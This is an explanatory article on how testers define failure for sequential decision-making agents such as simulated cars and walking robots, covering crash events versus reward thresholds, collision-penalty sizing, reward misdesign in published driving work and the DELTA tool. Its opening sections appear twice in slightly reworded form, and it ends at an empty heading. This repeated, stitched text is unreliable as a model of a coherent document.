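# How to define a crash when testing AI agents that drive, walk or act in sequence

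## What a failure criterion is and where it enters a test

A failure criterion is the rule for deciding whether one run of an agent counts as a failure. An agent here is a program that makes decisions in sequence, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next, such as a controller that steers a car many times a second or one that keeps a two-legged robot on its feet. Engineers often train such programs by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions, gets a numerical score for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. The result is usually a neural network whose behaviour nobody can establish by reading it. Testers therefore run the agent in many situations, mostly in simulators, and judge the outcomes. Software testers call a rule that separates right outcomes from wrong ones a test oracle, and a failure criterion is the test oracle for these agents.

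Driving has no obvious oracle, unlike sorting, where the list is either in order or it isn't. A car may hit a wall, scrape a barrier and carry on, stop for no reason on an empty road, or arrive an hour late. Someone has to decide which of these count as failures before a failure rate means anything.

### One episode of a driving agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated car that drives alone in TORCS, a 3D racing game that researchers use as a simulator. It is a convenient example because it has few rules. At every step the world is in some state, which includes the car's position, its speed and the bend of the track. The agent gets a summary of that state as fifteen numbers and chooses an action, such as a setting of the steering and pedals. The researchers were testing the car's policy, which is the mapping from states to actions that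 training has produced. Many policies give a probability for each action instead of a single choice. During tests, Uesato and colleagues had the car always take the most likely action, because this roughly halved its failure probability compared with drawing actions at random from those probabilities.

After each step the agent gets a reward, a single number. The racing car's reward is proportional to its speed along the centre line of the track, and hitting a wall brings a large negative one. An episode is one run from a starting situation until the run ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in it. (Training algorithms often count later rewards for less; the return here is the plain sum.)

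The initial condition is the starting situation that the tester sets. For the racing car, it is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers that give the positions and curvatures of points along it. The experimenters drew these shapes at random from a fixed distribution and threw out any track that crossed itself. A test case consists of one such track, the agent's run on it, and the verdict on that run.

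An episode can end by termination or truncation. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, defines termination as reaching an end state that belongs to the task itself, such as success, failure or a robot's fall. Truncation means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, stops the episode. The racing car's episode terminates when the car hits a wall. The cap of 3,600 steps truncates it, because the fifteen numbers describe position, speed and track but not time. If a time limit is part of the task and the agent can see how much time is left, Gymnasium counts running out of time as termination.

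The distinction arose from a problem in training. A learning algorithm estimates how much reward still lies ahead of each state. No reward lies ahead of an end state, but a truncated run would have gone on earning it. Older versions of the library returned a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending and recorded a stop by time limit in a separate field, which many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four web tutorials on a popular algorithm handled the difference correctly. A tester who relies on the same signal has a further problem, because neither kind of ending means that the agent failed. An episode can terminate because the car arrived or because it crashed, and a truncated episode may be an hour of faultless driving or a car that never left the start line.

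### The criterion as a function

Uesato and colleagues write the criterion as a function c(x, Z) that equals 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it did not. The initial condition is x, and Z is everything else that can differ between two runs from the same start, such as random choices inside the agent or noise in the simulator. The tester neither observes nor controls Z. For the racing car, c(x, Z) = 1 if the car hits a wall at any point on track x.

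The function evaluates a whole episode rather than each decision within it. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) show why in *MDPFuzz*, a tool that automatically generates test cases for agents. In CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, they took 1,000 runs of a strong driving agent, each 100 frames long, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in some of the frames. Overriding one frame in a hundred never led to a collision, and overriding half of them led to collisions in only 11.5% of runs. An agent that acts in sequence can recover from its mistakes, so a rule that flags every odd decision would flag many harmless runs.

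The variable Z can be surprisingly large. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed, including twice from a byte-identical command, and got two different outcomes, with benchmark scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. Both outcomes include that collision, so a criterion that fails any collision would return 1 for both, while one that fails every run scoring below 40 would fail only the outcome that scored 32.2. How much the noise matters therefore depends partly on the criterion, and also on the simulator. In Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, the same group found that repeated runs were identical to the last bit, which left the agent's own randomness as the only source of variation.

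Some tracks are harder than others, and a tester usually wants one figure for all of them. Let X be an initial condition drawn at random from a stated distribution. The failure rate is then

p = E[c(X, Z)],

where E is the average over both the draw of X and the noise Z. Because c takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is simply the probability that an episode fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine tracks in ten are gentle and the car fails on them once in 10,000 episodes, while the tenth has a hairpin on which it fails once in 100. Then p = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, about one episode in 900. If a second tester puts hairpins in half the tracks, p rises to 0.00505, about one in 200, for the same car and the same criterion.

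The choice of test conditions can greatly change a reported success rate. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) examines a controller that spins a reversing car through 180°. Its developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from one starting state. In a grid of 1,152 simulated trials that included rain, fog and different starting states, 18.7% came within the same 10° tolerance. Also requiring that the car no longer be spinning or sliding when normal driving resumed lowered the rate only to 16.9%. The paper attributes almost all of the drop to the test conditions. But the grid also varied two switching points in the controller's own schedule, so 16.9% describes that grid and does not predict success on a road.

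Testers use c for two jobs. In failure search, they look for any initial condition that makes the agent fail, and stop when c returns 1. In risk estimation, they estimate p. The basic method is to draw many initial conditions, run the agent once on each and take the share of runs for which c returns 1. Risk estimation takes more episodes. With tracks drawn at random, Uesato and colleagues needed about 1,000 episodes to find one failure of the racing car (the median of five trained agents, whose figures ranged from 200 to 2,700), and 11,000 to get an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Faster methods exist for both jobs, but they use the same c, which returns 0 for a car that misses the wall by a centimetre as well as for one that never leaves the centre line.

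### Reward, ending and verdict

Three rules apply to every episode: one sets the reward, one ends the run and one marks the test as failed. For the racing car a single event triggers all three, since a wall collision brings the penalty, terminates the episode and counts as the failure. This makes the three look like one rule. Suppose instead that the car earns up to 1 point per step, that touching a wall costs 100 points, that only an impact hard enough to stop the car ends the run before step 3,600, and that the tester fails any contact with a wall. Three possible runs then look like this:

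| Run | Return | Ending | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast (0.9 points per step), scrapes a wall once, carries on | 3,140 | truncation | 1 |
| Crawls (0.1 points per step), touches nothing | 360 | truncation | 0 |
| Drives fast, hits a wall hard at step 2,000 | 1,700 | termination | 1 |

The crawling car is the only run that passes, and it has the lowest return. The run with the scrape has the highest return and lasted to the time limit, but it fails. A tester who counted only runs that ended early as failures would miss the scrape. A tester who failed every run with a return below 1,000 would reject the crawling car and pass both collisions.

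Simulator designers make these choices differently. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the manual of a driving simulator, sets a default final reward of −5 for a crash and +10 for success. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* also subtracts reward for a collision, but it lets the episode continue, whereas MetaDrive ends it. Highway-env is a set of small driving tasks whose developers forbid negative rewards, because an agent facing a run of losses might learn to cause a collision just to end the episode. The rule is sensible for training, but a car that crashes late can keep nearly all the return it would have earned by not crashing.

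Time limits cause the same confusion, because whether an episode cut off at the limit counts as a pass or a failure depends on the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) covers two standard exercises that differ in this way. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and lasting 500 steps is a pass. In Mountain Car, it has to rock an underpowered car up a hill, and not reaching the top within 200 steps is a failure.

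A training score can also leave out something the tester cares about. The stunt controller's developers trained it to reduce a weighted sum of final heading error, collisions and jerk. That sum doesn't distinguish a car that has settled from one still sliding through the right heading. In twenty of the trials that completed the turn, the car was still sliding, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that acceptance criteria should include requirements absent from the training objective. I think there is a strong case for writing the failure criterion separately from the training score even when the two agree, as they do for the racing car.

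## What a failure criterion is and where it enters a test

A failure criterion is the rule that determines whether one run of an agent counts as a failure. An agent here is a program that makes decisions in sequence, each of which changes the situation for the next, such as a controller that steers a car many times a second or keeps a two-legged robot on its feet. Engineers often build agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions, gets a numerical score for them and shifts towards those that scored well. The result is usually a neural network, and nobody can establish how it will behave by reading it. Testers therefore run the agent in many situations, mostly in simulators, and judge the outcomes. Software testers call a rule that separates right outcomes from wrong ones a test oracle, and a failure criterion is the test oracle for these agents.

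Driving has no obvious oracle (a rule for judging whether a test passed), unlike sorting, where the tester can check whether the list is in order. A car may hit a wall, scrape a barrier and carry on, stop for no reason on an empty road, or arrive an hour late. Testers have to decide which of these count as failures before a failure rate is meaningful.

### One episode of a driving agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated racing car, which is a convenient example because it has few rules. The car drives alone in TORCS, a 3D racing game that researchers use as a simulator. At every step the world is in some state, which includes the car's position, its speed and the bend of the track. The agent gets a summary of that state as fifteen numbers and chooses an action, such as a setting of the steering and pedals. The test evaluates the agent's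 policy, which is the mapping from states to actions that training has produced. Many policies give a probability for each action instead of a single choice. During tests, Uesato and colleagues had the car always take the most likely action, because this roughly halved its failure probability compared with drawing actions at random from those probabilities.

After each step the agent gets a reward, a single number. The racing car's reward is proportional to its speed along the centre line of the track, and hitting a wall brings a large negative one. An episode is one run from a starting situation until the run ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in it. (Training algorithms often count later rewards for less; the return here is the plain sum.)

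The initial condition is the starting situation that the tester sets. For the racing car, it is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers that give the positions and curvatures of points along it. The experimenters drew these shapes at random from a fixed distribution and threw out any track that crossed itself. A test case consists of one such track, the agent's run on it, and the verdict on that run.

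*Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. An episode terminates when it reaches an end state that is part of the task, such as success, failure or a robot's fall. It is truncated when something outside the task, usually a time limit, stops it. Running out of time counts as termination if the time limit is part of the task and the agent can see how much time is left. The racing car's episode terminates when the car hits a wall. The cap of 3,600 steps truncates it, because the fifteen numbers the agent receives describe position, speed and track but not time.

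The distinction matters first in training. A learning algorithm estimates how much reward is still to come from each state. No reward follows an end state, but a truncated run would have continued to collect it. Older versions of the library returned a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending and recorded a stop by time limit in a separate field, which many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four web tutorials on a popular algorithm handled the difference correctly. Testers also can't infer failure from either kind of ending, because termination covers both arriving and crashing, and a truncated episode may be a faultless drive or one in which the car never left the start line.

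### The criterion as a function

Uesato and colleagues write the criterion as a function c(x, Z) that equals 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. Here x is the initial condition, and Z is everything else that can differ between two runs from the same start, such as the agent's random choices or simulator noise. The tester neither observes nor controls Z. For the racing car, c(x, Z) = 1 if the car hits a wall at any point on track x.

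The function judges a whole episode rather than single decisions, because an agent that acts in sequence can recover from its mistakes. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) show this in *MDPFuzz*, which presents a tool that automatically generates test cases for agents. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they took 1,000 runs of a strong driving agent, each 100 frames long, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in some frames. Overriding one frame in a hundred never led to a collision, and overriding half of the frames led to collisions in only 11.5% of runs. A rule that flagged every odd decision would therefore flag many harmless runs.

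The effect of Z can be large. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed, twice from a byte-identical command, and got two different outcomes, with benchmark scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, where the physics engine diverged. Since both outcomes include that collision, a criterion that fails any collision would return 1 for both, while one that fails every run scoring below 40 would pass one and fail the other. How much the noise matters therefore depends partly on the criterion, and also on the simulator. In Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, the same group found repeated runs identical to the last bit, which left the agent's own randomness as the only source of variation.

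Some tracks are harder than others, and a tester usually wants one figure for all of them. Let X be an initial condition drawn at random from a stated distribution. The failure rate is then

p = E[c(X, Z)],

where E is the average over both the draw of X and the noise Z. Because c takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is simply the probability that an episode fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine tracks in ten are gentle and the car fails on them once in 10,000 episodes, while the tenth has a hairpin on which it fails once in 100. Then p = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, about one episode in 900. If another tester puts hairpins in half the tracks, p rises to 0.00505, about one in 200, for the same car and the same criterion.

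The choice of test conditions can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) examined a controller that spins a reversing car through 180°. Earlier work had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from one starting state. In a grid of 1,152 simulated trials that included rain, fog and different starting states, 18.7% came within the same 10° tolerance. Also requiring the car to have stopped spinning and sliding by the time normal driving resumes lowered the success rate only slightly, to 16.9%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues attributed almost all of the drop from the earlier result to the test conditions. However, their grid also varied two switching points in the controller's own schedule, so the 16.9% is specific to that grid and does not predict success on a road.

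Testers use the failure criterion c for two jobs. In failure search, they look for any initial condition that makes the agent fail, and stop when c returns 1. In risk estimation, they want p, the probability of failure. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw many initial conditions, run the agent once on each and take the share of 1s. Estimation takes more episodes than search. With tracks drawn at random, Uesato and colleagues needed about 1,000 episodes to find one failure of the racing car (the median of five trained agents, which ranged from 200 to 2,700), and 11,000 to get an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Faster methods exist for both jobs, but they also use c to decide whether a run failed. The criterion returns 0 for a car that misses the wall by a centimetre, as it does for one that never leaves the centre line.

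### Reward, ending and verdict

Three rules apply to every episode: one sets the reward, one ends the run and one marks the test as failed. For the racing car a single event triggers all three, since a wall collision brings the penalty, terminates the episode and counts as the failure. This makes them look like one rule. Suppose instead that the car earns up to 1 point per step, that touching a wall costs 100 points, that only an impact hard enough to stop the car ends the run before step 3,600, and that the tester fails any contact with a wall. Three possible runs then look like this:

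| Run | Return | Ending | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast (0.9 points per step), scrapes a wall once, carries on | 3,140 | truncation | 1 |
| Crawls (0.1 points per step), touches nothing | 360 | truncation | 0 |
| Drives fast (0.9 points per step), hits a wall hard at step 2,000 | 1,700 | termination | 1 |

The only run that passes has the lowest return, and the run with the highest return fails even though it lasted to the time limit. A tester who failed only the runs that ended early would miss the scrape. A tester who failed every run with a return below 1,000 would reject the crawling car and pass both collisions.

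Simulator designers make these choices differently. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the manual of a driving simulator, gives a default final reward of −5 for a crash and +10 for success. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* also lists a penalty for a collision, but MetaUrban, unlike MetaDrive, does not end the episode there. In highway-env, a set of driving tasks for training agents, the developers forbid negative rewards because an agent facing a run of losses might come to prefer causing a collision to end the episode. The rule is sensible for training, but a car that crashes late can keep nearly all the return it would have earned by not crashing.

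Time limits cause the same confusion. Reaching the limit is a pass in some tasks and a failure in others, so no general rule can classify both correctly. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) covers a standard exercise of each kind. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and passes if it lasts 500 steps. In Mountain Car, it has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to get it up a hill, and it fails if it hasn't reached the top after 200 steps.

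A training score can also leave out something the tester cares about. The stunt controller was trained to minimise a weighted sum of final heading error, collisions and jerk. The heading error is the same whether the car has settled at the target heading or is still sliding through it. Twenty of the trials that completed the turn ended with the car still rotating or sliding. Chandra Shekar and colleagues therefore argue that acceptance criteria should include requirements absent from the training objective.

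### The tester's decisions, in order

The tester first chooses whether to define failure by an event in the world, such as a collision, or by a threshold on the return. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of failure a functional fault and the second a reward fault.

An event-based criterion requires a definition of the event. Pang and colleagues say this must be chosen case by case; they used collisions with vehicles or buildings for cars, and the head touching the ground for a walking robot. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses "crash" more broadly, for any CARLA run in which the car collides or fails to reach its destination within 200 steps. It reports a 7.2% failure rate for its driving agent across 1,000 random starting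 configurations. That figure presumably combines collisions with late arrivals, so readers can't work out the collision rate from it.

A benchmark score can grade collisions by severity. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies the score by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. But the function c has only two values, so the tester must either draw a line between a scrape and a serious impact or run a separate criterion for each.

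The tester then has to ask whether the agent could have avoided the crash. Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only if a perfect policy could have avoided it from the same starting state. Perfect policies are rarely available, so Kang and colleagues run a different, very reliable agent on each failed case and keep the case only if that agent succeeds. This check is lenient because it discards any avoidable crash that the second agent also fails to avoid, and that agent fails in 2.5% of random CARLA configurations.

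The last step is to count the crashes, and the counting rule can change the total a good deal. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if either the start or the path to the crash differs. By that rule, an updated version of MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes of a simulated walking robot in twelve hours, but grouping them by how the robot moved gave only about 13 clusters. Such crashes made up 3.32% of the episodes the tool ran, against 1.81% under random testing. The tool favours starts that look likely to lead to a crash, so only the random figure comes close to an estimate of p.

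## Choosing between a crash event and a reward threshold

A tester can fail an episode because something forbidden happened or because the agent collected too little reward. Zolfagharian and colleagues define both tests formally. A state is faulty if it breaks any stated requirement, such as "the car must not hit an obstacle". An episode has a functional fault if it contains a faulty state, however much reward the agent has collected by then. An episode has a reward fault if its return G is at most a chosen threshold τ.

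A crash is the most familiar functional fault, but driving through a stop sign is also one, even when the car hits nothing. As an example of a reward fault, Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a driverless car that reaches its destination an hour late. Avoiding one kind of fault often makes the other more likely. If the reward depends on arrival time, a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and gets a higher reward. The researchers search only for functional faults, which they consider more critical.

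### A fast crash and a slow drive

Zolfagharian and colleagues use the example of a car cruising on a highway. It gains one point for every time step above 60 mph and loses one for every step below. The run ends after ten seconds or at a collision, and the reward threshold is 100. Suppose that the ten seconds contain 200 steps, or twenty per second. The two tests then give these verdicts:

| Run | Return | Collision test | Reward test (τ = 100) |
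|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 mph throughout, no collision | 200 | pass | pass |
| Above 60 mph, collides at step 180 | 180 | fail | pass |
| Above 60 mph, collides at step 80 | 80 | fail | fail |
| Drops below 60 mph for 50 steps to avoid a lorry, no collision | 100 | pass | fail |
| 25 mph throughout, no collision | −200 | pass | fail |

The car that collides at step 180 passes the reward test by 80 points. The car that drives slowly, at 25 mph, fails it without hitting anything. The car that collides at step 80 fails both tests, but it fails the reward test only because its run was too short to earn 100 points. Any fast car that gets past step 100 before it hits something will pass the reward test. The car that brakes for the lorry does what a good driver would do, but it fails the reward test because of two and a half seconds of caution.

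Driving at 25 mph on a highway may well endanger other people. A tester who thinks so can add a minimum speed to the requirements, so that the slow car also has a functional fault. But someone has to think of that requirement first, whereas the reward test catches the slow car without it.

### How large a crash penalty has to be

If points are subtracted for a collision, a reward threshold will detect crashes reliably only if the penalty is large enough. Zolfagharian and colleagues warn that an episode with a functional fault can still earn an acceptable reward when unsafe actions carry a penalty. A short derivation gives the penalty size needed.

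Let P be the penalty, B the highest return that any crashing run collects before the penalty, and S the lowest return of any safe run. The reward test fails every crash only if the best of them ends up at or below the threshold, so B − P ≤ τ. It passes every safe run only if S > τ. A threshold that meets both conditions exists exactly when B − P < S, or

P > B − S.

On the highway, a car can collide on the last step after earning 200 points, while the slowest safe run returns −200. The crash penalty must therefore exceed 200 − (−200) = 400. At exactly 400, both runs return −200, so no threshold can separate them. With a penalty of 500, the best crash returns −300, and a threshold of −250 flags the same runs as the collision test.

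That threshold also passes the car that drives at 25 mph. A reward test that agrees with the collision test on every run must pass every run without a collision, so it is only an indirect way to detect collisions. A tester who also wants to fail slow cars can keep the threshold at 100, and a penalty of B − τ = 100 is then enough to fail every crash. The resulting failure rate combines collisions with slow driving.

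Longer episodes need larger penalties. An hour of driving at twenty steps per second has 72,000 steps, so the penalty would have to exceed 144,000. B and S also depend on which runs the tester considers. If an agent never returns less than 150 on a safe run, a penalty just above 50 separates its crashes from its safe runs. A more cautious version might return 120 on some safe runs, and that penalty would then be too small.

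In some standard exercises, the crash event and the reward threshold agree even without a crash penalty in the reward. An agent in Cart Pole earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, so a passing run returns 500 and a failing run at most 499. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that all passing runs therefore have the same return, which also makes reward a poor guide for a search. An agent in Mountain Car loses one point per step until it reaches the top or uses up its 200 steps, so it returns −200 if it fails and more if it arrives early. The return in both exercises depends only on how many steps the run takes, and success means lasting long enough or finishing soon enough. Someone who has tested only on tasks like these could easily miss the difference between the two criteria.

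### Penalties in published driving rewards

In driving, low reward is rarely a reliable sign of a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving and examines ten of them closely, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. For the nine where returns could be estimated, it compares a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a run in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher return.

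The reason is that the penalties are small compared with the rewards for driving. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues report on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst possible collision therefore cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Another of the ten, a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so a car moving at 20 km/h gains 100 points in half a second.

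The two remaining reward functions rank the parked car above the crash, and both satisfy P > B − S. In the first, from work on crossing junctions where the car's view may be blocked, the car loses 0.01 points per step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Runs last at most 300 steps, so a safe run returns no less than about −3, while a crashing run returns at best just under 0 before the penalty. Any penalty above 3 is therefore enough, and the actual penalty is 10. In the second, from LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, the car loses 0.1 points per step and another 0.1 for each step with acceleration. Runs last at most 1,200 steps, so no safe run returns less than −240, and the collision penalty is at least 500. Neither car gains points along the way, so a late crash has no accumulated reward to offset the penalty.

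Testers also apply thresholds to an agent's average return, and here a reward that ranks single runs correctly can still mislead. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a successful trip returns 10, a parked car −5 and a crash halfway −10. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving has the same average return as staying parked when

10p − 10(1 − p) = −5,

which gives p = 0.25. An agent that crashes on three trips out of four does as well as one that never leaves the kerb, although the reward ranks all three outcomes in the right order. A threshold of −5 on the average would approve anything slightly better than that.

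Knox and colleagues expressed this break-even point as a distance per collision for each of the nine published rewards. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimate legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. These figures are rough, but the gap is so wide that better estimates are unlikely to close it. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, which the researchers say should not be held to road standards.

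Developers have a reason to keep the collision penalty small during training. If it is too large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and it then stops improving. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start training from a competent policy or gradually raise the penalty as the agent gets better. A tester doesn't face this problem because the agent has finished training, so the tester can recompute its return with a penalty of 500. But the program that subtracts the penalty must already have detected the collision, so it could report the failure directly.

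### Scale, constants and shaping

A threshold also depends on details of the reward that are unrelated to safety. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same and the tester only has to raise the threshold from 100 to 1,000. Adding a constant to every step is harder to correct for, because longer runs gain more points. Suppose a developer wants no negative rewards, as in highway-env, and adds one point to every step of the highway example. The car now earns 2 points per step above 60 mph and none below. Every run that lasts the full 200 steps gains 200 points, so the tester raises the threshold from 100 to 300.

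However, a crash ends the run early, so a car that crashes collects only part of the bonus. The car that collides at step 140 used to return 140 and pass. It now returns 280 and fails, though it drives exactly as before. No other threshold would restore all the old verdicts, because it would have to be at least 300 to fail the car that braked for the lorry, which now returns 300, and below 280 to pass the car that collides.

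Reward shaping causes larger differences. Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results, in order to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used it. The shaped rewards included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, straying from the lane's centre or not steering straight. These usually favour good driving, but a car that changes lanes to keep clear of an erratic pedestrian loses points, and a threshold on the shaped return can then count its careful driving as a failure.

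A tester could remove the shaping and use only the part of the reward that measures results, if the developers had kept the two separate. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, and none of the eight described such a separation. A threshold may also change meaning when developers revise the reward, and all eight teams that explained their design process had revised it by trial and error until the agent behaved well enough. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discounting, ending conditions and step length, which makes it hard for outsiders to apply the same threshold to another agent.

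None of this affects a rule such as "fail any contact with a pedestrian". That rule still requires decisions, such as what counts as contact, but a reader can identify them without knowing how the agent was trained. For a claim about safety, this seems a stronger reason to use events than the fact that some late crashes earn high returns.

### Recovery from odd actions

Pang and colleagues argue for crash events on different grounds. They consider it too strict to test agents that act in sequence by looking for inconsistent outputs, as earlier methods for testing neural networks often did. An example of an inconsistent output is a network steering differently when the tester adds rain to the camera image. Pang and colleagues took a driving agent that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition and, two seconds into a run, changed its steering from almost straight (0.02) to a clear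 right turn (0.5). The car returned to normal within the next few frames.

Their larger steering experiment, described earlier, forced the wheel hard left or right in randomly chosen frames. The full results show how the number of collisions grows with the share of frames changed:

| Share of decisions changed | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
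| 50% | 11.5% |

By contrast, MDPFuzz found 164 collisions by changing only the starting situation, not the agent's decisions. The steering experiment may understate how often steering errors cause collisions, because random pushes to the left and right partly cancel out. A fault that always pulled the car the same way would probably cause more collisions. The experiment also involved only one agent and short runs. Still, its basic finding that a single odd decision seldom matters is convincing.

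On its own, the experiment does not favour a crash event over a reward threshold, because the return also covers the whole episode. A car that swerves once and recovers loses little under a reward for speed. The argument does apply to shaped rewards. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues collected subtracts half the square of the steering angle at every step, and another penalises steering that does not fit the current navigation command. With rewards like these, an agent loses reward for every odd action even if it recovers, so a threshold on the return brings back some of the strictness that Pang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

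### The case for testing reward

A car that never moves will pass a collision test. More generally, an agent can waste time, fuel or money in ways that no list of forbidden events covers. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that testers have neglected efficiency and that it matters as much as safety. Their examples include a robotic arm that does its job but uses more energy than it needs.

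They also argue that inefficiency can become dangerous. A delivery robot that keeps choosing congested routes spends more time in traffic, where it is more likely to have an accident or run out of battery. A reward test can catch the bad route choice on an ordinary trip, so the tester doesn't have to wait for an accident to discover it.

The difficulty is knowing how much reward to expect. The best possible return is usually unknown, and it differs between starting situations, so a fixed threshold is too strict for hard starts and too lenient for easy ones. He and colleagues built a tool called DELTA that gets around this by comparing two agents. It works in two phases:

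1. For two hours, the tool searches for starting situations in which the agent under test fails outright, and records everything the agent does.
2. It trains a second agent, the challenger, on those recordings alone. For another two hours it runs both agents from the same starts, and reports an "optimality issue" whenever the challenger's return exceeds the tested agent's return by more than a margin δ.

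The challenger's return is therefore a separate threshold for each start. He and colleagues set δ to zero in all their experiments, so a lead of any size counts. They tested DELTA on five simulated tasks: Cart Pole, Mountain Car, a two-link pendulum that has to swing up to a target height (Acrobot), a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and a two-legged walking robot (Walker2D). The figures below are averages over five repetitions, using the training method that worked best for the challenger.

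| Task | Safety failures (phase 1) | Optimality issues (phase 2) | Distinct issues | Mean return, tested agent | Mean return, challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 77.4 | 105.6 | 81.0 | 495.7 | 496.0 |
| Mountain Car | 167.2 | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | −129.8 | −128.2 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 5,450.0 | 467.4 | −81.3 | −84.2 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 |

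The optimality issues average 2,518 per task, about seven times the number of safety failures, but many are near-duplicates. To count distinct issues, He and colleagues divided the space of starting states into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one issue. The 3,752 issues in Mountain Car fall into only 58 cells.

In these noise-free tasks, each issue proves that a higher return was possible from that start, because the challenger achieved it. But the gain may be trivial. In Mountain Car or Acrobot, an agent has an optimality issue if it finishes one step later than the challenger. Two equally good agents will usually each win from some starts, so each would reveal "issues" in the other. Acrobot has the most issues of the five tasks, even though its challenger is no better than the tested agent on average, and if anything slightly worse. He et al. reply that the challenger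 only needs to win locally. That is true if the aim is to find room for improvement, but it is a much weaker reason to call each of 5,450 cases a fault.

They also tested a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, so one run per agent from each start was no longer enough. DELTA ran both agents five times from each start and reported an issue only if the challenger's returns were significantly higher in a statistical test. The number of reported issues fell from 1,738.8 to 87.8. Part of this drop occurred because ten runs per start instead of two left time for only about a fifth as many starts. But the number fell by a factor of twenty, so the wind and the stricter rule probably removed many of the small leads too. At the 5% significance level they used, up to one start in twenty would give a false alarm if the agents were equally good.

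The best evidence that inefficiency is related to danger comes from a repair experiment. He and colleagues trained the tested agent further on every run in which the challenger had earned more, then searched for safety failures again. Training on these runs, which were chosen by comparing rewards, reduced the number of failures to zero in Cart Pole, from 167.2 to 37.4 in Mountain Car, from 1,183.6 to 265.0 in Acrobot, from 154.4 to 106.2 in Hopper and from 251.8 to 105.0 in Walker2D.

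The original inefficiency did not necessarily cause the failures. In Cart Pole, an agent can earn less than the challenger only by dropping the pole or running off the track before step 500, so every optimality issue there is also a failure. In the two robot tasks, a fall ends the run, so the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The extra training data therefore included runs from which the agent could learn to avoid falling. An experiment that used only starts from which both agents stayed safe would test the claim about inefficiency directly.

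DELTA also inherits any flaws in the reward, because He and colleagues take the agent's training reward as the standard and treat its design as a separate problem. In the highway example, suppose the tested agent slows down for 20 steps and finishes safely with a return of 160. The challenger stays fast and collides at step 180, for a return of 180. With a margin of zero, the rule reports the safe agent as faulty. He and colleagues avoid the worst of these errors by testing for safety failures first and counting them separately, and they recommend DELTA only to developers who are satisfied with their safety testing.

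### When a reward threshold is the right criterion

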